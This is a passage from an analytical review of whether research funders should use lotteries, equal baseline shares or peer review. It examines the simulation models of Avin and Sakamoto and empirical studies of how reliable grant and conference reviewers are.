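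Avin concludes that merit dynamics may be a reason in principle not to manage science one project at a time. However, the experiment only partly tests what a funder fears, because the model has no fraudulent or failed projects.

In the sixth experiment, Avin measured how often researchers get their grants renewed. Avin's reason for asking is slightly cynical. If nobody can tell how good the rejected projects would have been, a funder can defend its record with impressive stories about the projects it funded, so it would like a rule that keeps funding the same people, whether or not they are the best choice. A more respectable argument for renewal is that experienced scientists are better placed to take on new projects.

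On a 150 by 150 grid with all three dynamics, the rules that renewed the most grants were the ones with the lowest totals.

| Rule | Renewal rate | Total significance |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents-only | 100%, by design | Relatively low |
| Best-visible | High | Relatively low |
| Lottery | Low | Relatively high |
| Triage | Low | Relatively high |
| Perfect-information | Low | Relatively high |

Avin's explanation is that newcomers have no earlier investment in a topic, so they are more likely to work on new or neglected topics, which tend to be worth more once discoveries have reduced the value of familiar ones.

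The perfect-information row is the most interesting. The low renewal rates under the lottery and triage follow almost automatically from the rules, because the lottery gives returning researchers no advantage and triage makes them all compete for the visible half of the grants. The perfect-information funder could renew every grant, but it usually prefers a newcomer because there are about four newcomers for every returning researcher and some of those newcomers will have landed on better squares.

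This result is weak evidence about whether experience matters in real science, because the model's researchers don't improve with practice. A returning researcher has only a place on the landscape, and most of the value nearby may already be gone. Avin accepts that there are reasons to think experienced researchers would bring benefits despite the loss of diversity, and that these would count against the result.

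### The puzzle about size

Avin's main claim is that random selection does much better than peer review when the landscape is large. He argues that this is because explorers matter more "when there is more landscape to explore relative to the size of the community". This explanation doesn't fit the experiments in the published paper, though it sounds reasonable.

It does fit the earlier version, in which Avin compared a 50 by 50 grid with a 500 by 500 grid, using the four original rules and letting each project reveal only the 3 by 3 block around it. On the small grid, the best-visible, incumbents-only and lottery rules performed about equally, with the lottery slightly behind because it made no use of past successes. On the large grid, the lottery performed far better than the other two. Avin explained that new hills on a large grid usually appear outside the visible area, whereas on a small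 grid the funder can see more of the landscape and has a better chance of spotting them.

The number of researchers in that version was the size of the landscape raised to the power 3/4. If size means the number of squares, $A$, then the number of squares per researcher is

$$\frac{A}{A^{3/4}} = A^{1/4},$$

which increases with the size of the grid, whereas the published version holds it at 200.

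| Version | Grid | Researchers | Squares per researcher | Visible at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 50 × 50 | 354 | 7 | 72% |
| Earlier | 500 × 500 | 11,180 | 22 | 33% |
| Published | 100 × 100 | 50 | 200 | 10% |
| Published | 150 × 150 | 112 | 200 | 10% |

(Avin may have meant the length of a side when he wrote "size". In that case the earlier grids had about 19 and 106 researchers, or 133 and 2,364 squares for each of them. The large grid is still much emptier than the small one.)

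In the published experiments, a larger landscape doesn't mean more landscape per researcher, and reviewers don't start with a smaller share of the grid in view. The density of hills is also the same at every size, so the chance that a new hill appears out of sight should be about the same on a large grid as on a small one. Crowding and hidden hills can therefore explain why peer review loses, but not, by themselves, why it would lose by more on a larger grid.

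Some of the apparent effect could come from measuring totals. At a fixed density, a 200 by 200 grid has four times as many researchers as a 100 by 100 grid. If they are equally productive, every rule's total will be four times as large, and so will the gap between any two rules. On a graph of totals, a constant 20% advantage for the lottery would look as if it grew with size.

Chance also matters more on small grids. At the published density, a 50 by 50 grid would have only 12 or 13 researchers, who would complete about 125 projects in 50 years. The starting positions of a few researchers could easily hide a real difference between two rules, especially with only five runs of each. This might partly explain why the choice of rule seems to matter only from 100 by 100 upwards.

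The terrain may also change with the size of the grid. Avin doesn't say whether the program draws the widths of hills from a fixed range or makes them proportional to the grid. If hills are wider on a larger grid, a researcher who moves one square per grant will take longer to climb them, which would disadvantage rules that renew many grants. Even if the widths stay the same, the highest point on a grid with more hills is likely to stand further above the rest. Fewer of the grid's squares would then reach 70% of the maximum, the level at which a project counts as a major discovery. It is hard to guess which rule that would favour.

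These explanations are all inferences, and Avin tests none of them. The simulation code is public, so others could test them. One way is to keep the grid at 150 by 150, change only the number of researchers, and report each rule's total as a percentage of the perfect-information rule's total. If Avin's explanation is right, the lottery's advantage over peer review should grow as the number of researchers falls.

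There is some reason to expect a lottery to have a larger advantage when researchers are sparser. With one researcher for every 400 squares, reviewers would begin with only 5% of the grid in view, half the usual share, so the best-visible rule would exclude even more of the good projects. But fewer researchers would also mean less crowding and fewer discoveries that devalue other people's work, which ought to help peer review. The published experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They support the claim that, at one particular density of researchers, a lottery can beat peer review in a broad field where reviewers are short-sighted. They don't show that a field with few researchers and many untried ideas needs a lottery more than a crowded field does.

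Avin says that nobody should base policy directly on the results of a single idealised model. *Breaking the grant cycle*, the Cambridge doctoral thesis in which he began this work, had already made the fairly restrained claim that a lottery would be better than peer review in "a significant subset of cases". In a 2018 discussion of how a funding lottery might work, Avin added that such models seem mainly to help by clarifying the concepts people need when they weigh exploration against expert judgement. Even so, he ends the simulation paper by suggesting that people could start by advocating funding methods that allow more exploration.

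## Do the results survive when the model's assumptions change?

Much of the variety in Avin's model comes from turnover. Researchers who fail to get a grant leave for good, and the newcomers who replace them start at random points. This helps the lottery a lot because it turns down most returning researchers. If newcomers mostly worked on the same things as existing researchers, rapid turnover would add much less variety.

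Sakamoto built a landscape model in which both assumptions can vary. He also added baseline funding, which governments have traditionally provided through block grants to universities. Like Avin, he found that a funder usually does best by awarding some money competitively and some without competition. But dividing the noncompetitive money equally generally works as well as a lottery, and works much better in a field that few outsiders enter.

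### Adding equal shares

Sakamoto's landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares with four Gaussian hills, each of height 30 and width four. Every square also gets a random extra height between 0 and 1, so the slopes are slightly uneven. Twenty scientists start at random positions and always move to the highest neighbouring square. They collect 90% of the significance of each square they visit and leave the rest.

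Each round, the funder gives out 50 units of resources, and one unit pays for one visit on average. The number of visits follows a Poisson distribution, so a scientist with one unit has a 37% chance of making no visits that round. A scientist with ten units can cross a large part of a hill, whereas Avin's researchers move one square per grant.

The funder divides a competitive share $p$ of the money equally among the five scientists who found the most significance in the previous round. It divides the rest equally among $n$ scientists drawn at random. This second part is a lottery if $n$ is 5, and baseline funding if $n$ is 20, because every scientist then gets an equal part of it. With $p = 0.6$, for example, the five top performers get 6 units each, and the remaining 20 units give either 4 units to each of five lottery winners or 1 unit to each of the 20 scientists.

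The competitive part of Sakamoto's model rewards researchers for recent results, whereas Avin's best-visible rule ranks projects. Sakamoto argues that this difference shouldn't matter much, because both methods send money to topics already known to be good. The difference does mean that reviewers' vision range plays no part in his model.

Scientists whose applications fail can stay in the field. They leave only after two rounds in a row without doing any research, and a newcomer then takes their place. With probability $q$, the newcomer comes from another discipline and starts on a random square. Otherwise the newcomer comes from an existing laboratory and starts on the same square as a randomly chosen scientist already in the field. Sakamoto calls $q$ the "openness" of the discipline. Avin's model corresponds to $q = 1$.

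Sakamoto ran each setting 1,000 times and measured what share of the landscape's total significance the scientists found. The main experiments all use the same starting landscape, so averaging over runs evens out luck in where scientists start and who wins funding, but the results could still depend on peculiarities of that landscape. He varied the landscape in separate experiments.

### Open fields and closed fields

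When every newcomer was an outsider ($q = 1$), the community found the most when the funder awarded 60% to 80% of the money competitively. With hardly any competitive money, scientists found all the hills early but worked through them slowly. With only competitive money, they quickly used up the hills they knew about and took a long time to find the others.

In this case, giving out the non-competitive money by lottery produced about the same results as dividing it equally. Sakamoto suggests that either method lets a newcomer who lands near a hill do enough work to start winning competitive funding. So even in the conditions most like Avin's, the lottery has no special advantage. Avin's simulations are evidence for funding some work that reviewers wouldn't choose, but a lottery is only one way to do that.

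The results were very different in a closed field ($q = 0$). When the funder split its money between competition and a lottery, the community found more at every stage as the competitive share rose, so it was best to have no lottery. This is because every newcomer starts where somebody else is already working. Nobody brings a topic back once the last person on it leaves, and the scientists gradually end up close together. Competitive funding at least gathers them around a hill, whereas a lottery gathers them wherever the winners happened to be.

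Equal shares largely prevented this. Everyone could keep working, so few scientists dropped out, and the rest stayed spread out enough to find all the hills fairly soon. The best proportion of competitive money was 60% to 80% in the short run but 20% to 40% in the long run. Equal shares also beat the lottery at every mixture of competitive and non-competitive money, except very early in a run.

| | Best competitive share with a lottery | Best competitive share with equal shares | Which method finds more |
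|---|---|---|---|
| Every newcomer is an outsider ($q = 1$) | 60–80% | 60–80% | About the same |
| No newcomer is an outsider ($q = 0$) | 100% | 60–80% at first, 20–40% later | Equal shares, except very early |

Turnover therefore helps an open field, where it replaces someone in a poor position with someone who might have a better idea, but harms a closed one, where it replaces someone in an unusual position with a copy of someone else.

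For fields in between, Sakamoto varied $p$ and $q$ in steps of 0.01 and compared the two methods after 50 rounds, using the competitive share that worked best for each. Equal shares did significantly better when fewer than about one newcomer in five came from another discipline. Above that, the lottery was slightly ahead. But a lottery could beat pure competition with fewer outsiders. Once they made up about one newcomer in 20, the best policy with a lottery was to give away roughly half the money at random.

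Nobody knows $q$ for most disciplines, and Sakamoto treats this as a reason to prefer equal shares. In a second version of the model, a new hill appears at a random place whenever the remaining significance falls below a threshold. He let the field settle for 1,000 rounds, then measured the rate of discovery over the next 10,000. Replacing equal shares with a lottery could reduce that rate by more than half in closed fields. In open fields, it could increase the rate, but by less than 15%. A funder who doesn't know how open a field is therefore risks losing much more by choosing the lottery than by choosing equal shares.

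The second version also produced the strange result that a small lottery can be worse than none. In a completely closed field, awarding all the money competitively yielded about 130 units of significance per round, while awarding 5% of it by lottery yielded only 86. With no lottery, the first five scientists to win funding kept it forever, and they covered several topics because they had started in different places. Sakamoto suspects that the small lottery lowered the yield by letting newcomers in. He doesn't recommend permanent funding for five people, since real scientists eventually retire.

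### How long can someone survive in a bad position?

Sakamoto explains the advantage of equal shares with a formula. Consider a scientist in a poor region who can't win competitive money. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that this person gets nothing done in a round. That can happen because the scientist doesn't win the lottery, or because the scientist wins but is unlucky with the research. With $N$ scientists and $R$ units of resources,

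$$\alpha = 1-\frac{n}{N}+\frac{n}{N}\,e^{-(1-p)R/n}.$$

If scientists leave after $d$ idle rounds in a row, the expected number of rounds before this one leaves is

$$\tau = \frac{1-\alpha^d}{\alpha^d(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $d = 2$, this simplifies to $(1+\alpha)/\alpha^2$, which is easy to check. Call the expected time $T_0$ for someone who was active in the last round and $T_1$ for someone who was idle. One more round passes in either case, so

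$$T_0 = 1+\alpha T_1+(1-\alpha)T_0, \qquad T_1 = 1+(1-\alpha)T_0.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $T_0 = (1+\alpha)/\alpha^2$.

With 20 scientists, 50 units, $p = 0.6$ and five lottery winners, $\alpha$ is about 0.755, and the scientist lasts about 3 rounds. With equal shares instead, $\alpha$ is about 0.368, and the scientist lasts about 10 rounds. The next table gives the results for other settings.

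| Competitive share | 5 lottery winners | 10 lottery winners | 20 equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 5.5 | 24.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 5.9 | 161 |

The first column hardly changes. Putting more money into a lottery with five winners makes the prizes bigger, but three quarters of the scientists still get nothing in any given round. Under equal shares, the extra money reaches everyone, so people stay in the field much longer.

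In the 60% row, both methods pay for one visit per scientist per round on average. Under the lottery, a scientist with no competitive money therefore makes about three visits before leaving, compared with about ten under equal shares. Ten squares from its top, one of Sakamoto's hills adds about 1.3 units of significance, only slightly more than the random unevenness of the ground. A scientist who starts there without competitive money has roughly enough time to reach the top on an equal share, but usually not under the lottery.

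Sakamoto proves that $\tau$ rises as the non-competitive money reaches more people, whatever the values of $p$, $R$, $N$ and $d$. The proof makes no assumptions about the shape of the landscape, but it is about how long people survive, and longer survival doesn't always mean that the community discovers more. In an open field, equal shares also keep people around longer, with little or no benefit.

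The size of the effect also depends on how much money there is per person. Suppose the same 50 units had to support 100 scientists. At $p = 0.6$, an equal share would be a fifth of a unit, and a scientist would last 2.7 rounds, against 2.2 with five lottery winners. Nobody can last less than two rounds under these rules, so equal shares would be only a slight improvement. Even this result depends on an assumption that favours equal shares, that a fifth of a unit buys a fifth as much research as a whole unit. Sakamoto acknowledges that a very small grant might pay for no research at all, which would make equal shares ineffective. On the other hand, one person can do only so much research in a round, and adding that limit to the model would make large prizes less effective.

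Sakamoto's funder draws new lottery winners each round, so a scientist can win four units and have nothing in the next round. Spreading the same prize over several rounds would give the winner longer to work on an unpromising idea. Sakamoto didn't test this compromise between a lottery and baseline funding.

He did test many of his other assumptions. Equal shares remained better in closed fields when he used two or six hills, or let ten people win competitive grants. Wider hills reduced the advantage because scientists had less low ground to cross. When the funder could combine competitive grants, a lottery and equal shares, the best mixture nearly always left out either the lottery or the equal shares.

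As in Avin's model, all researchers are equally able. A real funder that gave everyone an equal share would have to decide who counts as a researcher. Sakamoto suggests that universities could do some of this screening when they train and hire people, so the quality control that panels now provide would happen earlier.

### Explorers who run out of money

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim about survival in a more detailed simulation, where large language models play researchers, reviewers and funders over ten years. Each researcher has areas of expertise, a memory of past results and a budget. Research costs money, university researchers have to win competitive grants, and anyone whose budget runs out leaves.

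Jin and colleagues compared three types of researcher: explorers, who prefer distant topics; exploiters, who continue along their existing lines; and cautious explorers, who often move to topics near their own expertise. All three began with equal funding and reputation. At first, explorers were the most likely to remain active, but by year ten only 41.1% were still active, compared with about 53% in the other two groups. The explorers' papers had been accepted less often (29.8% of the time, against 39.2% for exploiters), and they had won less funding.

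Communities made up mostly of explorers covered more topics at the beginning but lost more people, and over the full ten years they were less diverse than communities of mostly cautious explorers. The difference was small, averaging less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was unexpected because the group that made the biggest jumps would be expected to produce the most variety. Jin and colleagues conclude that policies meant to encourage exploration should also help exploratory researchers stay in the field.

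They also varied the total amount of funding. In communities of university researchers who could submit one new paper per project, 49% of the original population was still active after ten years when the number of grants grew with demand, compared with 39% when it was fixed. Fixing the number of grants also raised the share who never won one from 22% to 37%.

The paper doesn't report a comparison with a lottery or with baseline funding, so it supports only one step in Sakamoto's argument, namely that competitive funding can drive explorers out before their exploration produces useful results. It is also unclear how closely language models resemble human reviewers. The simulated researchers submit real papers that the program retrieves from a database, and the reviewers read only the title, abstract and topics. Explorers may do badly because reviewers dislike unfamiliar work, or because the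 program matches them with less suitable papers.

### Putting data into the landscape

Nearly all the numbers in Avin's and Sakamoto's models are invented. In *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, Harnagel (2018) argued for models between abstract simulations and real communities. As an example, Harnagel built an epistemic landscape model of grant funding that uses bibliometric data (statistics about scientific publications) and empirical results on peer review.

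Harnagel found that both a pure lottery and a modified lottery performed about as well as perfect selection on a landscape that changed as research proceeded. Avin had found the same kind of tie in an average of five runs with invented numbers, so Harnagel's result makes it less likely that the tie was a fluke. Harnagel concludes that adding randomness to funding is worth exploring further through pilot studies, which seems about right for this amount of evidence.

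Publication data, however, cover only research that was funded, completed and published, while the case for lotteries depends on the value of the projects that funders reject. A landscape based on publications could make random choice look too good if rejected projects are usually worse than published ones in ways that don't show up in the literature, or too bad if funders reject the most original work.

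### The missing rule

A tie with perfect selection is also less impressive than it sounds, because the perfect-information funder doesn't plan ahead. It ranks projects one at a time, without considering what each would reveal about the surrounding landscape.

A funder following any of Avin's other rules doesn't plan either. The lottery and triage rules support unfamiliar work, but they select it at random. So the simulations show that chance can do better than a short-sighted funder. A funder that set out to explore might do better than both.

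Such a funder wouldn't need to know the value of unfamiliar projects. It could, for example, score each proposal $x$ as

$$\text{score}(x) = v(x) + c\,D(x),$$

where $v(x)$ is the reviewers' estimate of its value, $D(x)$ is its distance from the nearest past or current project, and $c$ is how much the funder cares about exploring. Proposals that reviewers can't judge could all get the same average value for $v$. With $c = 0$, the funder is close to ordinary peer review. With a large $c$, it looks for the emptiest parts of the map.

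A rough calculation suggests how much this might improve on chance. On Avin's 100 by 100 grid, the lottery starts about 450 people at random places over 50 years, including the original 50. Together they reveal about 60% of the squares, because many of their areas overlap. If a funder could space the same 450 people so that no areas overlapped, they would reveal up to 94%. The funder couldn't quite reach that, because it can choose only among applicants, but with 40 newcomers to choose from each year, it should get well above 60%. A less ambitious funder could just avoid paying two people to work on the same square.

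Avin mentions that later models could include a funder that explicitly favours diversity, which he says would affect the division of labour most directly. He cautions that it isn't clear whether a real funding scheme could define and measure diversity successfully. This is a reasonable concern about using such a rule in practice, but a simulation can still include it, because the program can measure the distance between two projects by counting squares. Until somebody compares a lottery with a funder that favours diversity, we can't learn from the landscape models whether a lottery is a good way to explore or just better than not exploring.

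Measuring distance between real projects has become easier. Jin and colleagues have a language model turn each paper into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compute how far the paper is from its author's recent work. Their funding program can even subtract points for distance, using the formula

$$\tilde{e} = e - \lambda q,$$

where $e$ is the applicant's ordinary score and $q$ (unrelated to Sakamoto's openness) is how far the applicant has moved compared with other applicants. A negative $\lambda$ would turn this penalty into a bonus for exploration. The experiments they report all use $\lambda = 0$, so they tested neither.

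Their results also give some support to Avin's reservation. They call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Of the papers closest to their authors' past work, 54.0% were disruptive, compared with 46.9% of the most distant papers. Moving far from one's own past work is evidently not the same as taking a field somewhere new. A funder who rewarded distance might also get proposals that describe familiar research in unfamiliar vocabulary. A lottery avoids both problems because nobody has to define novelty, although the research it funds can only be as varied as the applications it receives.

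### More than two dimensions

Any measure of distance between projects depends on how many dimensions they can differ in, and Avin and Sakamoto both allow only two. Adding dimensions would help researchers get off small hills and would also change how much reviewers can see.

On Avin's 100 by 100 grid, 50 researchers initially reveal about 10% of the 10,000 possible projects. If projects instead differed in four ways, with ten options for each, there would still be 10,000 of them, but each would have many more close neighbours. At the same vision range, each researcher would reveal about 165 projects on average instead of 21, and the 50 together would reveal about 55% of the field. Reviewers could see only 38% at the longest range Avin tried, so peer review might do better against the lottery than it did in his experiments.

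The opposite happens if the extra dimensions add new projects instead of rearranging the old ones. With 100 options in each of four dimensions, there would be 100 million possible projects, and 50 researchers would reveal about one in 10,000. So a funder can't conclude much just from the fact that real research has many dimensions. The funder also needs to know how many worthwhile proposals resemble something reviewers already understand.

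Sakamoto's survival formula is the same in any number of dimensions, but equal shares might be less useful when the landscape has more dimensions. In his model, equal shares mainly help by supporting people while they cross low ground, and extra dimensions provide more ways around it.

The NK landscape, which comes from biology, is a standard tool for modelling landscapes with many dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* explain that $N$ is the number of components that contribute to a system's performance, and $K$ is how much each component's contribution depends on the others. In research, the components might be choices such as the instrument, the organism and the statistical method. Changing one choice alters a project's value slightly when $K$ is low, but can make a good project worthless when $K$ is high. Past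 results would then be a poor guide even to very similar proposals, and a funder would lose little by ignoring reviewers.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson use NK landscapes to argue that results from smooth landscapes may not hold on rugged ones. Sakamoto replies that innovative research often leads to a series of similar papers, which wouldn't happen if slight changes usually ruined a project. This is a good reason to reject extreme ruggedness, though a series of similar papers can also mean that a topic is fashionable.

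The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem raises a related doubt in *Should we fund research randomly?* (2019). He argues that supporters of lotteries overestimate how often a project is so exploratory that nobody can tell why it would matter. In his view, unfamiliar projects are less isolated than this suggests, because scientific activities belong to what the philosopher Hasok Chang calls "systems of practice", networks of activities with overlapping aims. A project can share a technique with one field and a practical goal with another.

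Bedessem's example is the work of George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who were investigating how genes relate to enzymes in 1941. They grew the mould *Neurospora* in media that lacked certain nutrients, and chose vitamins that interested agricultural and food companies. A food chemist with no opinion about genes could therefore have seen some value in the project, but a two-dimensional map of genetics wouldn't show that connection. Bedessem criticises ordinary peer review on similar grounds, and would prefer a more decentralised way of choosing projects than a panel or a lottery.

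If he is right, reviewers could judge more proposals than Avin's standard vision range allows, provided the funder asked the right people. But it is easier to trace a project's connections after it has succeeded than to notice them in an application. Reviewers who see the connections may also still misjudge the proposal. Zur Hausen's colleagues understood his proposal, but most of them thought he had the wrong virus.

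## How far can reviewers really see?

The lottery's advantage in Avin's simulations shrank as reviewers saw further, so the case for a lottery depends on how far real reviewers can see. The simulations measure that distance in grid squares, which have no obvious real-world size. Avin estimated a size from an experiment on a real grant competition.

### From keywords to squares

The experiment took place at an American medical school that was offering seed grants for research on endocrine-related disease. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The proposals were anonymous and about six pages long. Reviewers worked alone and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

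A librarian then labelled the proposals with keywords from the standard list for indexing medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. (A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs.) They ranked the proposals by this share, so their scale runs from the least novel proposal in the competition to the most novel.

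Going from the least novel end of the scale to the most novel lowered a proposal's score by an estimated 2.7 points. Scores rose with novelty at first, though, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. The estimate comes from 689 scores for applicants from within the university, and it depends heavily on statistical controls for things like topic and publication record. Without those controls, the difference was only a quarter of a point and could have been due to chance.

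Avin reads the result as follows. Reviewers like proposals best when about half of the terms are new, and scores fall sharply once more than 70% are new. He assumes that researchers know this, so each new project keeps 50% to 70% of the content of the last one, and one square on the grid represents that much change. If a researcher keeps a share $s$ of the content with every move, a share $s^d$ remains after $d$ squares. Reviewers stop funding proposals when less than 30% is familiar, which happens beyond

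$$d = \frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln s}.$$

| Content kept with each move | Squares until only 30% is familiar |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 11.4 |

The first two rows cover Avin's assumption, and his standard setting of two squares falls between them. He says that three squares would leave 6% to 25% of the content familiar. This seems to be a slip, since the multiplication gives 12.5% to 34%. The difference doesn't matter much, because the lottery still did better at three squares.

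The assumption about how far researchers move matters more. If they typically keep 80% of their content from one grant to the next, the limit is already beyond the longest range in the simulations. (The same field would then contain more squares, so reviewers wouldn't necessarily see a larger part of it.)

A more basic problem with the conversion is that Avin treats the novelty scale as the share of a proposal's terms that are new, when it shows the proposal's rank among its competitors. A proposal at 70% on the scale is more novel than 70% of the others, but its content could still be almost entirely familiar. One table in the original paper loosely describes the measure as a share of new terms, which may have caused the confusion. The keywords came from a list for indexing existing research, so very few could have been new anyway. We therefore can't use the experiment to set the 30% cutoff,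 and a vision range of two is a guess.

It is also doubtful that the experiment measured vision. If reviewers couldn't judge the most novel proposals, their scores for those proposals would probably vary more, with some reviewers guessing high and others low. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel proposals were lower than scores for conventional ones but no more scattered.

Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. A reviewer whose past work had little in common with a proposal scored it about one point higher than a reviewer from the same specialism. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. By contrast, the reviewers in Avin's model turn down whatever they can't assess.

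The novelty penalty may not have been a mistake, since the most novel proposals may have been worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true quality of the 150 proposals.

### Do reviewers agree with each other?

*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) examined how much funding decisions depend on who sits on the panel. It used the scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. Each proposal went to one of 45 panels of seven to 13 members, and the council funded 620 proposals (23%).

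The method creates slightly different panels by resampling the scores. For a panel of nine, the computer draws nine scores at random from the real nine, so some members count more than once and others not at all. It then ranks the proposals again and repeats the process many times.

| Outcome over all the simulated panels | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
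| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 proposals that won grants, 59% lost in at least one of the redraws. This percentage makes the process look less reliable than it is, because "sometimes funded" includes proposals that almost always win as well as those that win half the time. But the members of a real panel have all heard the same discussion, so Graves and colleagues expect the decisions of two separate panels to differ more than the redraws did.

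Pier and colleagues reported in 2018 that agreement was low among reviewers of the same NIH applications. Letting reviewers talk doesn't reliably help. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an earlier study by Pier's group in which discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels.

The largest recent study covers four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications and estimated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects differences between applications. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging helps. If one review has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has reliability

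$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

These funders typically obtain three to five reviews, which raises reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, takes $3(1-\rho)/\rho$ reviews, or eight for the most reliable of the four funders and 14 for the least reliable.

Completely removing the differences between harsh and generous reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how a particular reviewer reacts to a particular application. Choosing specialists as reviewers doesn't seem to help either, since they disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers. They may have been assessing harder applications, or noticing real problems about which informed people differ.

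Some evidence looks much better for peer review. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a large European fellowship programme. The three reviewers' scores for a proposal were typically only 5.4 points from their average on a scale of 0 to 100. But when most proposals are about equally good, reviewers can give similar scores and still fail to rank them reliably. This happened at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, where reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four but the least reliable.

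Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

Avin's best-visible rule has no such noise, because the funder knows the exact value of every visible project. Real panels are therefore worse than his at choosing among familiar proposals. Adding noise to the model wouldn't necessarily favor the lottery, though, because his peer reviewers lose partly by crowding researchers onto the same hill, and random mistakes would reduce that crowding. The simulation is worth running with noisy scores to see which effect is larger.

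### Do scores predict results?

Agreement is a separate matter from accuracy. Ten reviewers with the same prejudice would agree perfectly and could all be wrong.

Much of the evidence on reviewers' accuracy comes from the NIH and its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. NIH panels give each application a percentile, with lower being better, and researchers have compared these percentiles with what the grants later produced.

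- For 1,492 of the heart institute's cardiovascular grants, a better percentile didn't consistently go with more citations (Danthi and colleagues, 2014, as Wang reports).
- Lauer and colleagues (2015) looked at 6,873 of the institute's grants over 30 years. According to Wang, percentiles separated grants that produced a top-tenth paper from the rest with an "area under the curve" of 0.52. This means that if you take one grant of each kind at random, the successful one has the better percentile 52% of the time.
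- Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* is an annotated edition of a 2015 paper by Li and Agha, who examined about 130,000 successful NIH applications. They did find that grants with better percentiles were more productive.
- Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in that dataset with percentiles of 20 or better. Among these, the percentile was a poor guide to productivity.

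The last two results are compatible. Scores might distinguish an excellent application from a mediocre one without putting the excellent ones in the right order. With funding lines at around 10% in some NIH institutes, panels mostly have to rank excellent applications against each other. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, conclude that the NIH should use peer review to identify the strongest applications and then draw lots among them.

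But studies of funded grants can't establish how well peer review works overall, because they leave out the applications that panels liked least. Suppose scores and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and the funder takes the top 20% by score. Among the winners, the correlation will be only 0.26. The panel will look rather poor to anyone who studies only its grants, even though the projects it chose are on average 0.7 standard deviations better than the whole pool. A weak correlation among funded grants could therefore come from a useless panel or a fairly good one.

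Including the few grants a funder makes below its usual line doesn't fix this, because the funder chose them for some special reason. Funders also often renegotiate projects after the review, so the cited research may differ from the proposal reviewers scored.

The heart institute came close to a proper test when the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly gave it money for 165 grants it would normally have rejected. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared these with 458 grants above the usual funding line and found no clear difference in citations per dollar. This suggests that the exact position of the line doesn't matter much, but we still don't know how the applications that got no money would have turned out.

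### Following the rejected papers

Wang avoids this problem by studying conference papers instead of grants. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Many rejected papers appear elsewhere, where researchers can cite them.

The purpose was to test the reasoning behind "golden tickets", which let one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used a version since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The idea is that averaging scores hides valuable information, because a proposal that one reviewer loves and three dislike may be more promising than one that everybody finds acceptable.

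Reviewers would have the chance to use a golden ticket fairly often. In one Swiss competition, 22% of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer vote above the funding line. At ICLR, 62% of rejected papers had at least one score at or above Wang's estimate of the acceptance threshold.

The main analysis covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when the scoring scale was unusual. Wang imagined that the conference had a few extra places each year and filled them by several rules. *Panel mean* takes the papers with the highest average score. *Highest score* takes those with the best single review. *Minority support* takes papers with a large gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers. *Score variance* takes the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, whether the outlying scores were high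 or low. The lottery draws from all rejected papers.

If one paper has scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3 and another has four scores of 5, the second ranks higher under the panel-mean rule (an average of 5 against 4.25), but the first ranks higher under the minority-support rule.

Wang then looked up each paper's citations within two years and converted the count to a percentile among that year's submissions. The next table shows the results when the number of extra places equalled 10% of the number of accepted papers.

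| Rule | Average citation percentile compared with the lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Score variance | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Panel means also beat the lottery when there were fewer places, and their lead was largest, at 10.7 points, when there were fewest. Minority support did about as well as the lottery. At the 10% budget, the two were equivalent within a margin of five percentile points, but with half as many places the data were too imprecise to establish equivalence.

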